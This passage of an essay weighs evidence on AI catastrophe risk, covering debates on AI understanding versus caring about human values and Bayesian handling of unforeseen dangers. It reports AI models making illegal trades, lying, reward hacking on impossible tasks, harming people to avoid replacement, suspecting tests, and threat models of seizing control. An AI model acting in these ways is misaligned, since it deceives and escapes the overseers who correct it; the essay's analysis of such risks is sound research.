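- People may be able to get a usable judgment out of it about how good or bad an outcome is.
- The system may care about those values, in the sense that they guide what it does.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligent AI to understand human values, and had always thought that making it care about them would be hard. Barnett's argument was about a separate problem, getting judgments of outcomes that people could use. MIRI had called this the value identification problem and described it as difficult, yet GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, in plain language that anyone could check. Barnett concluded that one of two supposedly hard problems now looked much easier, but did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anything.

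Yudkowsky replied that this misread the old argument, because he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He said the difficulty was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of those values mattered because it made this harder. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need bearings but was never held back by a lack of them.

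Others also defended MIRI's position by arguing that anybody can already get a decent moral judgment by phoning a stranger, but this doesn't make a powerful AI act on the answer. They added that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals, because a system that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry and economics too, and so do worse at many tasks, while a system that doesn't care about people can be just as good at chemistry.

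Barnett answered with quotations from MIRI's earlier work. The 2017 talk had said that the serious question was how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". It named two critical tasks: learning what to value, and connecting the result properly to the part of the system that chooses actions. Only the second task concerns making the AI care. A MIRI reference article had also said that if the right goal were simple to write down, building a nice AI might not be especially hard. Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard, and that its members were now remembering only one of them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that the group should have said more about making AI care. People on MIRI's side also granted that they had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

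In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the 2007 essay saying that it was about the complexity of what has to go into an AI's preferences, not about what an AI could predict. Barnett replied that a usable judgment would simplify even that problem, because the AI would only have to care about one function's output instead of the whole of human value. Yudkowsky objected that such a function must exist physically somewhere, and that if it is a person pressing a button, a capable AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett thought that supervisors could stay in control, partly because checking work is usually easier than doing it. By this point the argument had moved from what GPT-4 had refuted to whether people can safely supervise a very capable AI, which GPT-4 does much less to settle.

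By 2025, the threat argument no longer depended on anyone writing down a bad goal. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training but would be disastrous in a much more powerful system. Carlsmith, reviewing the book, accepts that such drives are a real worry but thinks that understanding human values makes an AI system more likely to care about them. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so their later motives can form around those concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which did not make humans care about spreading their genes as such. But natural selection could not have done so, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about.

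### Which likelihoods the two sides disagree about

GPT-4 judged outcomes sensibly and did what people meant. Both sides can agree that, at least for systems built like GPT-4, this counts heavily against "literal goals", the danger that an AI causes a catastrophe by following a badly written goal. They disagree about how much of MIRI's estimate depended on that danger. Another danger is "indifference", in which an AI causes a catastrophe because it understands human values but doesn't care about them. The two sides also disagree about whether GPT-4's good behaviour was less likely if indifference is the real danger than if no catastrophe is coming.

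Suppose a pessimist started at 80%, and the evidence eliminates literal goals completely. The new estimate depends on both disagreements:

| How the 80% was divided | Evidence equally likely under indifference and no catastrophe | Evidence half as likely under indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 30% literal goals, 50% indifference | 71% | 56% |
| 2% literal goals, 78% indifference | 80% | 66% |

Yudkowsky's reply belongs at the bottom left, where almost nothing changes. In arguing from MIRI's old texts, Barnett makes no claim about caring, so the argument requires only the top left. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that understanding makes caring more likely belongs somewhere on the right.

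Much of the public argument was about what MIRI had written years earlier. Those writings are evidence of what people were worried about at the time, so they help to choose between the rows, but not between the columns, which depend on how AI systems work. The column matters more in this example. Someone who never worried about literal goals should still lower their estimate by about 13 points if GPT-4's behaviour was half as likely under indifference.

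The best reason to think it equally likely is that a system trained to predict human writing will produce humane sentences whatever its goals are, if it has any. As a model learns more about the world, human values and every rival goal become easier to instil in it. The relative difficulty of instilling human values is what matters, and better understanding may not change that.

On the other hand, developers reward good conduct directly as well as training models to predict text, so training penalizes a model with bad motives whenever those motives show. Some participants in the 2023 discussion also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting human preferences and had none of its own. Nobody could settle this by looking inside the model, so confidence that it didn't care was as hard to justify as confidence that it did.

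Yudkowsky also thought the same years had brought bad news. He saw the success of deep learning, the method behind GPT-4, as a huge reason for pessimism because its products are so hard to understand, and the central role of language models as a small reason for optimism. This resembles the strong surprise in the running example. The systems that made literal goals look less likely were also harder to inspect than the ones MIRI had hoped for, and a forecaster who gives that enough weight could end up above 80%.

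### The case for alignment by default

In November 2025, the AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso claimed much more broadly that developers were already succeeding at alignment and that their existing methods would probably be enough. The older theory predicted that stronger training would make AI systems pursue goals that humans don't share. Companies had since greatly increased their use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score, but the models mostly became better at doing what their developers wanted.

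Garriga-Alonso argued that even the well-known examples of bad behaviour looked more like attempts to please. In one experiment, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had a model play a stock trader. One colleague passed on inside information about a merger, and another told the model that everyone was counting on it. The model made the illegal trade, and Garriga-Alonso argued that it did so because it had inferred that its users wanted it to. He also cited a finding that instructions strongly discouraging or encouraging such behaviour brought its frequency close to 0% or 100%, respectively.

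Lying also seemed fairly easy to reduce. Cundy and Gleave had trained a detector to recognize lies from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for passing it. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. *Reward hacking*, getting a high score by cheating, was rarer than Garriga-Alonso would have expected from so much reinforcement learning, and new releases seemed to reduce it further. He argued that if each generation of models is well aligned, developers can use it to help align the next.

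Some readers did not recognize the models Garriga-Alonso described. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked just like what they wanted. Others tried the same document and suspected that the model couldn't read the scan. Garriga-Alonso attributed the false quotations to unreliability more than dishonesty, but accepted them as slight evidence against his view. Another reader cited Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even though it was told to say if a task was impossible.

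Garriga-Alonso thought the strongest objection was that the models of 2025 were too weak to take over the world. A model that would seize power if it could has no reason to try when it is bound to fail, so its good behaviour would reveal little about what it wants. He answered that the models were also too weak to hide their plans. They wrote out their reasoning before acting, researchers could read it, and nobody had seen a model plot to take over the world. If a model had wanted to, that should have shown up in its reasoning even if it was unable to succeed.

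This answer is good if the model's written reasoning is a fairly complete record of what it is doing. One critic in the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* suggested that the newest models might understand their situation well enough not to make attempts that would fail. Another of Garriga-Alonso's critics expected future designs to reason internally, without writing anything people could read. That would not undo the evidence from 2025, but later models could then behave equally well without giving the same reassurance.

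There is some evidence on whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Jan Leike of Anthropic reports in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the company found training data that was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The finished model was much less suspicious and also behaved much better. If suspicion had been the only reason for its good behaviour, we would expect its behaviour to get worse. This was a single model, and other changes in training may have contributed to the improvement.

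### Whether good behaviour carries over to more capable systems

Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning lied or cheated often, but results had improved by November. Anthropic measures alignment with an AI "auditor" that tries to provoke bad behaviour in realistic scenarios, and another model grades the results. On this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September than the May models had, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Fairly simple changes to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misconduct, in which models harmed people to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

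Leike describes aligning current models as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read what the models produce and see whether it is good. Once models do work their developers can't follow, the developers will be improving a test score without being able to check what the score means.

His colleague Evan Hubinger reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which appeared in November 2025. Hubinger considers current models "pretty well aligned", but thinks this is only weak evidence about the dangers that worry him most. Two years earlier, he had given three reasons why AI systems might develop harmful goals, with a probability that each would prove catastrophic:

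| Source of the danger | Earlier probability | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text prediction alone produces a system with harmful goals | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful personality from among those the model can imitate | 10–15% | none given |
| Reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks produces a system that seeks power | 20–25% | none given |

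Hubinger lowered the first figure because larger and larger models had kept predicting text without showing goals of their own. He had already thought this danger unlikely, so the figure fell by only a few points.

Harmful personalities, by contrast, had appeared, but so far they were easy to catch because they stated their intentions in their written reasoning. Hubinger expects them to become harder to catch. A weak model can play a villainous robot from science fiction but imitates a superintelligence badly, so training favours the robot. A stronger model can also imitate what it thinks a real superintelligence would do, and if that character is hostile, it will be much better at hiding its hostility. If he is right, good behaviour from the characters current models play is limited evidence about how later models' characters will behave, even if the training method stays the same.

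Hubinger argued that developers had not yet done much of the training that would cause power-seeking. A system trained to run a business for years, for example, would get better results by acquiring money and influence. Systems without such training would behave well whether or not that training is dangerous, so their good behaviour is little evidence either way.

How far the evidence transfers therefore depends on when the danger would first become visible. Suppose a forecaster at 40% divides it as follows, and gives each part a likelihood for the good behaviour seen so far:

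| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models already have dangerous tendencies, which would normally show | 10% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| Models already have dangerous tendencies and hide them | 5% | 1 | 5.5% |
| Dangerous tendencies will appear only in more capable systems | 25% | 1 | 27.5% |
| No catastrophe | 60% | 1 | 65.9% |

The new estimate is 34%. The evidence has nearly eliminated one danger, but most of the risk came from others. Garriga-Alonso would dispute the likelihood for dangers that appear later, because if reinforcement learning tends to produce a desire for power, several years of steadily increasing its use should have produced some early signs. A forecaster who agrees and lowers that likelihood to 0.5 should arrive at an estimate of 24%. Hubinger replies that early signs should appear only once models train on the right kind of task. The disagreement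 should narrow as developers do more of that training, provided they can still recognize the signs.

Carlsmith and Leike point out that the evidence may not have to transfer very far. Carlsmith hopes for AI systems that are capable enough to help with alignment research and follow instructions about as reliably as current models do. Such systems could have quite strange motives and still be safe in practice. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes that no human would make, but they are often reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. Leike argues that humans only need to align a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and whose work they could still read, because that system could then take on the harder problem.

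This replaces one long extrapolation with several short ones, but the risks of the short ones add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next, the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 60%. Garriga-Alonso argued in his reply to Hubinger, however, that no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, as engineers do when a bridge falls. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised a different problem. Human researchers catch one another's errors partly because they think differently, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to share the same blind spots. A subtle mistake could then pass unnoticed from one generation to the next.

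Yudkowsky doubts that even a promising method could be tested safely, because the AI systems available for testing are too weak to kill everyone if the method fails. He is right about the final test, but earlier tests on weaker systems are still useful. A method that fails on weak systems is unlikely to work on strong ones, so each success rules out some of the ways it could fail. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the remaining ways involve abilities that the tested systems lack.

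Evidence of better alignment can also arrive with evidence of greater danger. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A model that disobeys half as often but can do ten times as much damage may be more dangerous. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had expected, but the low end of his range for existential risk was still 5%.

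## Assigning probability to dangers nobody has described

In the running example, a quarter of the catastrophe estimate is in the catch-all, the entry for catastrophes by mechanisms not on the list. To update that entry by Bayes' rule when someone refutes A, a forecaster needs its *prior* (its probability before the evidence arrives) and its likelihood. The forecaster can estimate both for mechanism B by thinking through how B would happen, but can't do that for a mechanism nobody has described.

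### How much the missing numbers matter

Suppose someone proves that A cannot operate, and the proof has a likelihood of 1 under B, C and no catastrophe. If the undescribed dangers are unrelated to A, the catch-all's likelihood is also 1, and the estimate falls from 20% to 13%, as before. If most of them would need the same conditions as A, the proof was much less likely to appear in a future where one of them causes a catastrophe, and the catch-all's likelihood might be only 0.2. The catch-all then counts for 1 point instead of 5, and the estimate falls to 8/88, or 9%.

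The prior can matter even more. The table below varies the size of the catch-all and keeps the other four entries in their original proportions.

| Catch-all before the proof | Estimate before | Estimate after, if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.2 | Estimate after, if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 13% | 28% |

Three forecasters who agree about every described danger, and about the proof, could therefore end up anywhere from 8% to 28%.

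The likelihood is sometimes easy to find. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, borrows an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush in which the only hypothesis on the list is that Mary is pregnant, and the evidence is a positive test. The catch-all is that she is not pregnant, so its likelihood is the test's false positive rate. But if the hypothesis is the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles, the catch-all covers every rival that anyone might ever propose. The probability of the same experimental result would vary widely among those rivals, most of which are unknown.

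One way around this is to use the average likelihood of the hypotheses on the list, which the philosopher Michael Strevens suggested and quickly dismissed. In the running example, the average over A, B, C and no catastrophe is 0.75, which gives an estimate of about 12%. But splitting "no catastrophe" into two entries would raise the average to 0.8 without any change in the world. New theories can also be very unlike the old ones. Special relativity made it certain that light in a vacuum has the same speed for every observer in steady motion, and as Romanovskiy points out, the average likelihood across the theories before Einstein was lower.

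The prior is difficult for a similar reason. Before testing a theory, scientists often judge how plausible it is by how simple it is or how well it fits with what they already know, and they need to know its content to do that. Romanovskiy compares the catch-all to a container of names. We don't know how many names are in it or what they are, and even if we knew a name, we wouldn't know what theory it stood for.

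The philosopher Patrick Maher thought people could have opinions about theories they have never seen. For example, someone might doubt that the next theory in a field will be simpler than all the existing ones, or prefer to bet that it will be false. Romanovskiy grants this, but thinks many people would refuse such a bet and say they had no idea.

### Leaving the number out

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed assigning no probability to the catch-all. Each investigation would have its own limited set of hypotheses, and the rules of probability would apply only within that set. In the running example, this means calculating as if A, B, C and no catastrophe were the only possibilities. Before the proof, the three dangers make up 15/95 of the total, or 15.8%. Afterwards, B and C make up 7/87, or 8.0%. Neither figure depends on the catch-all, but both show only how likely a catastrophe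 would be if the list were complete.

Salmon reports in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* that Shimony considered science difficult and frustrating, and so thought people should give fairly low priors to the hypotheses they have thought of and a fairly high one to the catch-all. A forecaster who agreed, but published the 8% without its condition, would badly understate the risk.

Salmon wanted to avoid the catch-all by comparing theories only with one another, since the ratio of two theories' probabilities doesn't depend on what else might be true. That ratio may be enough for a scientist choosing which theory to work with, but it isn't enough for estimating the risk of catastrophe, because we can know that B is a third more probable than C without knowing how probable a catastrophe is.

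Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962, part of which appears in *The “catch-all” factor*. Leonard Savage said that any list of hypotheses can be completed by adding "something else". In principle, a person has a probability for any observation given "something else", though a particularly vague one. Savage thought this would work if one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable.

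George Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else". He argued that a hypothesis can't be used in Bayes' rule unless it gives probabilities for the data, which only a well-defined hypothesis does. Dennis Lindley replied that a probability calculated from a list of hypotheses assumes there is nothing new, and that if somebody proposed a brilliant new hypothesis the next day, statisticians would add it to the list.

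Barnard answered that such probabilities are not comparable. Suppose he tests two pennies, considering a different set of alternatives for each, and finds that each has a one-third chance of being unbiased. He would have no reason to act the same way in both cases, because each figure holds only if its own set of alternatives is complete. Egon Pearson suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but forget it when they reach the answer.

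Catastrophe estimates are open to the same objection. If one forecaster considered three mechanisms and another considered thirty, and both say 8%, they have not agreed about the risk unless they also say how much danger they think their lists miss. Savage's condition is also less helpful here than it sounds. The catch-all in the running example is improbable, at 5%, but it makes up 5 of the 20 percentage points of total danger, or 25%. If its likelihood is 1, that share rises to 42% after A is refuted.

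### Whether "something else" is a proper hypothesis

The philosopher Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, takes the opposite view from Barnard. Awareness growth means considering a possibility for the first time. In her example, a person receives a wrapped book and thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems. The person has never heard of short stories, so those fall under "something else".

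Many philosophers have argued that we can't assign a probability to "something else" because we don't know what it contains. De Canson replies that we can still know useful things about it. If someone receives a book from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably not anything as ordinary as a novel or a collection of poems. The recipient may find it easier to say how probable "something else" is than to choose between a novel and poems. De Canson adds that if a physicist told her about two candidate theories, supersymmetry and quantum gravity, she would understand them no better than "some other theory". If she had to understand a theory to assign it a probability, she could not assign one to the named theories either.

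De Canson also argues that the ordinary rules of probability require a catch-all. Anyone who considers the possibility of rain must also consider the possibility of no rain. In the same way, anyone whose list does not cover every possibility already has a hypothesis that covers the rest.

Romanovskiy is less convinced by the comparison with physics. A layperson may not understand the Standard Model, but somebody does, whereas nobody understands the contents of the catch-all. He also replied to an earlier version of de Canson's argument that people often assume provisionally that their list is complete, without having concluded that it is.

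For catastrophe estimates, I find de Canson's position on whether the catch-all is legitimate more convincing. Because "no catastrophe" is already on the list, the catch-all contains only futures in which AI causes an existential catastrophe within the period. We can therefore say something about how likely a piece of evidence would be if the catch-all were true. For example, evidence that people can reliably shut down any AI system would be surprising if almost any AI catastrophe were coming, described or not. Barnard's "something else" gave no such information about the penny.

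But Barnard's question still limits how precise the answer can be. A forecaster might defend a likelihood between 0.2 and 1 for the refutation of A, with no reason to prefer any value in that range. An honest estimate would then be 9% to 13%, stated together with the prior it assumes.

### Shaving new theories off the catch-all

De Canson says that when the person with the wrapped book learns about short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", while novels and poems keep their old probabilities. John Earman described new scientific theories similarly in 1992. He said they are "shaved off" the catch-all, which reserves probability for theories that nobody has thought of yet.

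Earman was not satisfied with this, partly because each new theory leaves less probability for the next. If the catch-all starts at 5% and each new theory is given half of what remains, the first gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and the tenth only about 0.005%. Earman worried that later theories would eventually start too low to have much of a chance.

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. A theory that starts at 0.1% reaches 50% if the evidence is a thousand times as likely under it as under its rivals. But forecasters may never have evidence that strong about a catastrophe that has not happened, so the starting figure matters more for threat mechanisms than for most scientific theories. The order in which people think of dangers also has little to do with how serious they are. If the tenth mechanism looks as dangerous as the first, the forecaster should conclude that the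 catch-all was initially too small, rather than give the tenth mechanism 0.005%.

Earman also objected that shaving leaves the probabilities of the old theories unchanged, which is not what happens in a scientific revolution. The probability given to special relativity came from the theories of Lorentz and Abraham as well as from the share reserved for unknown theories.

### The food inspector

In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) developed an approach called *open-minded Bayesianism* for such cases. They explain it with the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive.

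The probability of that result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about one in three thousand, if it is careless. If the inspector initially thought the two equally likely, she should now think a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives out of five would be very surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she thinks of a third explanation, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result.

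Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot raise the probability of this new hypothesis, because a hypothesis that was not on the list has a probability of zero and stays there. Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's approach, the inspector gives it the prior it would have had if she had thought of it before ordering, and subtracts that prior from the catch-all's probability. She then applies the five test results to all three hypotheses.

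If the three explanations have equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Leaving aside the catch-all, the probability of a careless kitchen has fallen from near certainty to 0.03%. This doesn't depend much on the prior. If the inspector thinks only one set of strips in a thousand is contaminated, the probability of contamination still ends up at about 86%.

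The careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. Under open-minded Bayesianism, a new hypothesis never changes the relative probabilities of the old ones, but it can become more probable than all of them if it explains the old evidence better. Romanovskiy thinks this answers Earman's complaint about relativity.

The approach has two versions, which differ in how they treat the rest of the catch-all:

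- The *vocal* version represents its prior by a symbol, τ, and its likelihood by another, and carries both through every calculation. In the running example, the catastrophe estimate before any refutation would be τ + (1 − τ) × 15.8%. Putting in 5% for τ gives the familiar 20%, but Wenmackers and Romeijn do not think it sensible to put in a definite number.
- The *silent* version leaves the catch-all out and assumes that the truth is on the current list, as Shimony suggested. Its estimate would be 15.8%.

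They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when somebody proposes a new hypothesis. Since τ has no definite value, new hypotheses can't use it up, so Earman's worry that each new one would get a smaller share does not arise.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, find it unclear what a symbol like τ means. If τ has a definite value that the forecaster doesn't know, each new hypothesis uses up some of it. If τ has no definite value, it is hard to see how it limits the probability a new hypothesis can take. In practice, a catastrophe estimate also needs a total, and neither interpretation gives one.

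Sterkenburg and de Heide also show that open-minded Bayesians may not converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, whereas ordinary Bayesians almost surely will if the truth is on their list. The problem is that people can keep proposing false hypotheses that fit all the data so far, and each new one gets credit for evidence that was already known. Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to give new hypotheses no credit for old evidence. But then the five positive tests would not count in favour of the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, and the inspector would have to do a new test, such as trying a strip on something she knows is clean.

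Threat mechanisms can be made to fit old evidence too. After an AI system misbehaves in some strange way, a writer can easily describe a route to catastrophe that would have made the incident likely. The inspector takes little risk in counting the old tests as evidence for contaminated strips, because that explanation is simple and she could check it in a minute. A mechanism with many details chosen to match past incidents should start with a much lower prior, or receive no credit until it has predicted something new.

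The rule of keeping the old ratios probably also has exceptions, as Romanovskiy argues. Suppose a forecaster learns that AI systems might secretly cooperate, and realizes that cooperation would also make mechanism B easier but would not affect C. B should then become more probable relative to C. Strevens's alternative is to draw up a new list whenever the forecaster becomes aware of a new possibility, assign new priors, and reapply all the old evidence. This takes more work and gives the forecaster more freedom to choose convenient numbers, but it handles such cases. For most newly described dangers, keeping the old ratios is a reasonable starting point.

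### Adding a new danger on top of the old total

Suppose a researcher describes a fourth mechanism, D, and the forecaster thinks it has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe. The researcher has only described a danger that was possible all along, so the forecaster should take the 2 points from the catch-all, which falls from 5% to 3%, and leave the overall estimate at 20%.

It is a mistake to add D to the list and leave the catch-all at 5%. Doing so raises the estimate to 22% and lowers "no catastrophe" to 78%. If researchers describe five such mechanisms, the estimate reaches 30%. A forecaster who updates this way and reads a lot about AI risk will become steadily more worried, whether or not the reading contains any evidence.

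If D turns out to be a particular version of B, its probability should come out of B's 4% rather than the catch-all. Similarly, on learning that poems can be in verse or prose, de Canson's book recipient would divide the probability of poems between the two.

Naming a danger can justify a higher total. Suppose the forecaster gives D a prior of 1%, leaving 4% in the catch-all, and then notices that some known incidents were four times as likely if D is the real danger as under any other hypothesis. The forecaster had previously treated those incidents as equally likely under every hypothesis, including the catch-all. Correcting this raises D's weight from 1 to 4, so the dangers add up to 23 out of 103, and the estimate rises from 20% to 22%.

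This applies the inspector's reasoning to a threat mechanism. The description of D showed that the catch-all's likelihood should have been 1.6 instead of 1. The increase is legitimate only if the forecaster had not already raised the catch-all's probability because of the same incidents, and if D was not invented to fit them.

The total can also rise because the old catch-all was too small. If careful study convinces the forecaster that D alone deserves 7%, the old 5% catch-all can't cover it. With A, B and C unchanged, the new total must be 22% plus something for dangers still undescribed. The forecaster is correcting an earlier mistake, and should ask whether the remaining catch-all is too small for the same reason.

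### Returning a refuted danger to the catch-all

The opposite error is to move a refuted mechanism's probability into the catch-all, which leaves the estimate unchanged, as with A earlier. The effect is clearest if critics also refute B and C. The correct figures below assume that each refutation was equally likely under every possibility still on the list.

| Mechanisms refuted | Correct estimate | Estimate if their shares go to the catch-all |
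|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A | 13% | 20% |
| A and B | 9% | 20% |
| A, B and C | 6% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster in the right-hand column has no described dangers left but is still as worried as at the start, so no refutation could lower this person's estimate.

When a mechanism that came out of the catch-all is refuted, a forecaster should not add its probability back to the catch-all. Suppose D took 2 points from the catch-all, and someone then proves that D cannot happen. Those 2 points were the probability of futures in which D causes the catastrophe, and the proof has ruled those futures out. Similarly, if the wrapped book turns out not to be short stories, the recipient is left with novels, poems and "something else still", and has no reason to restore "something else" to its former size. The correct estimate after D is refuted is 18/98, or 18.4%, slightly lower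 than before anyone had thought of D.

Somebody who makes both errors would go from 20% to 22% when D appears and stay at 22% after its refutation, with 7% in the catch-all. A refuted argument would have permanently raised this person's estimate, and ten such arguments would raise it from 20% to 40%.

Moving a mechanism's probability to the catch-all is correct only when the forecaster has stopped listing the mechanism without gaining evidence that it will not cause a catastrophe. For example, a forecaster may delete a mechanism because it is too vague to deserve its own line, in which case the total probability should not change. The same can apply to an argument that its advocates abandoned without finding a flaw in it.

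### Ord's entry for unforeseen dangers

Some people do publish a number for dangers they can't describe. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of a range of risks will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses these entries, among others:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
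|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |

"Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. Only the "unforeseen" row is a true catch-all. The "other" row covers five dangers that Ord names: dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. If someone showed that nanotechnology was harmless, the "other" row should shrink, and the "unforeseen" row should hardly change. If someone described a new human-made danger and gave it a 1 in 100 chance, the "unforeseen" row should fall by that amount, from 3.3% to 2.3%.

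Aird was surprised that Ord considers unforeseen dangers about 33 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as nuclear war. Aird also found it unclear what the AI row in Ord's table includes. Ord writes mostly about an AI system that seizes control, but also mentions a gradual handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If the AI row's estimate of 1 in 10 covers only the seizure of control, the other two dangers have no obvious place in the table. They can't go in the "unforeseen" row, because Ord foresaw them. A forecaster who uses a catch-all category therefore needs to say what the named categories cover.

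The "unforeseen" row also covers every kind of human activity, so it can't be used directly as the catch-all in an estimate of AI risk. Ord warns that any of the figures could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 3, which Aird thought sounded surprisingly precise for this subject. Even that range puts the risk from unforeseen dangers between 1 in 90 and 1 in 10, the top of which equals Ord's estimate for AI.

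## Evidence on how many dangers remain unconceived

Ord's range for unforeseen dangers is very wide, but some evidence bears on how large an estimate for them should be. Historians of science can check how often earlier scientists overlooked the theory that later replaced their own. Psychologists have measured how well people notice gaps in a list of possible failures, and the nuclear industry has accident records to compare with its engineers' predictions.

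### Stanford's argument

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of good theories. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, considers this the most substantial threat to *scientific realism*, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. The argument goes like this:

1. Scientists often accept a theory by elimination. They rule out all the candidates they know of except one, and conclude that this one is probably true.
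2. Past scientists who reasoned this way repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time at least as well, and that later scientists accepted.
3. Present scientists are similar to past ones in the relevant respects.
4. Present scientists are therefore probably overlooking such alternatives too, so elimination is unsafe.

One of Stanford's cases is pangenesis, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the offspring. On this theory, a parent's features directly cause the child's. Darwin never considered the kind of theory biologists now accept, in which parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause, the hereditary material that shapes them both.

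A forecaster who refutes mechanisms A, B and C and concludes that AI will not cause a catastrophe is also reasoning by elimination. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that if Stanford is right, and there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best known one, then the catch-all (the hypothesis that some unconceived theory is true) should be about as probable as the best known theory. The best known theory can then never rise above about 50%, however many of its known rivals scientists eliminate.

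### Whether past oversights predict present ones

Stanford's main evidence comes from three nineteenth-century scientists who studied heredity: Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that individual failures do not show that science as a whole fails. Other scientists soon thought of what these three had missed, and today's scientific community is much larger.

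Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, adds that being bad at noticing something is not evidence that it exists. For example, a person's tendency to miss tigers does not make it likely that one is nearby. Stanford's cases show that scientists tend to miss alternatives that exist, but they do not show how many exist now.

The sample is also biased, because it consists of theories that scientists later replaced. Stanford could not include current theories, since nobody knows whether they have unconceived rivals. The three biologists also theorized about the same thing one after another, so at most one could have been right by today's standards. Ruhmkorff concludes that the effective sample size is one.

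The same history could even be reassuring. If each field has only a few plausible theories, every theory that scientists discard leaves fewer ways for the current one to be wrong, so it is more likely to be right. But Ruhmkorff does not claim to have shown that plausible alternatives are scarce, and thinks defenders of current theories still need to provide some evidence of this.

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, drops the inference from past to present and instead challenges anyone confident in a theory to explain why that confidence would survive learning about every serious alternative. This approach avoids the problem of the biased sample, but it does not indicate how many alternatives to expect.

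Rowbottom also argues that scientists can overlook much besides theories. Even when they have the right theory, they can miss much of what follows from it. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that eighteenth-century British scientists saw little point in studying them further, but there was more to find, including Kelvin waves, a type of ocean wave that the Earth's rotation traps along coasts.

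Unconceived possibilities can therefore affect the named entries in a catastrophe estimate as well as the catch-all. Mechanism B may have a route to catastrophe that nobody has noticed, which would make B's 4% too low. Researchers may also have failed to think of a test that would expose a danger or rule it out. Rowbottom's example of an overlooked method is the blind experiment, which was possible for centuries before the first recorded one in the late eighteenth century.

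### From theories to dangers, and to safeguards

Heredity must work somehow, so if every known theory of it is wrong, an unknown one is right. But if every known mechanism for an AI catastrophe fails, there may be no catastrophe at all. The 50% ceiling therefore doesn't apply to forecasts unless undescribed dangers are about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI is to cause none, and Stanford's cases give no reason to think so.

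Most possibilities involving AI that nobody has yet thought of are presumably harmless or useful, and some may prevent catastrophes. These might include a way to inspect an AI system's goals or a political agreement that nobody has proposed.

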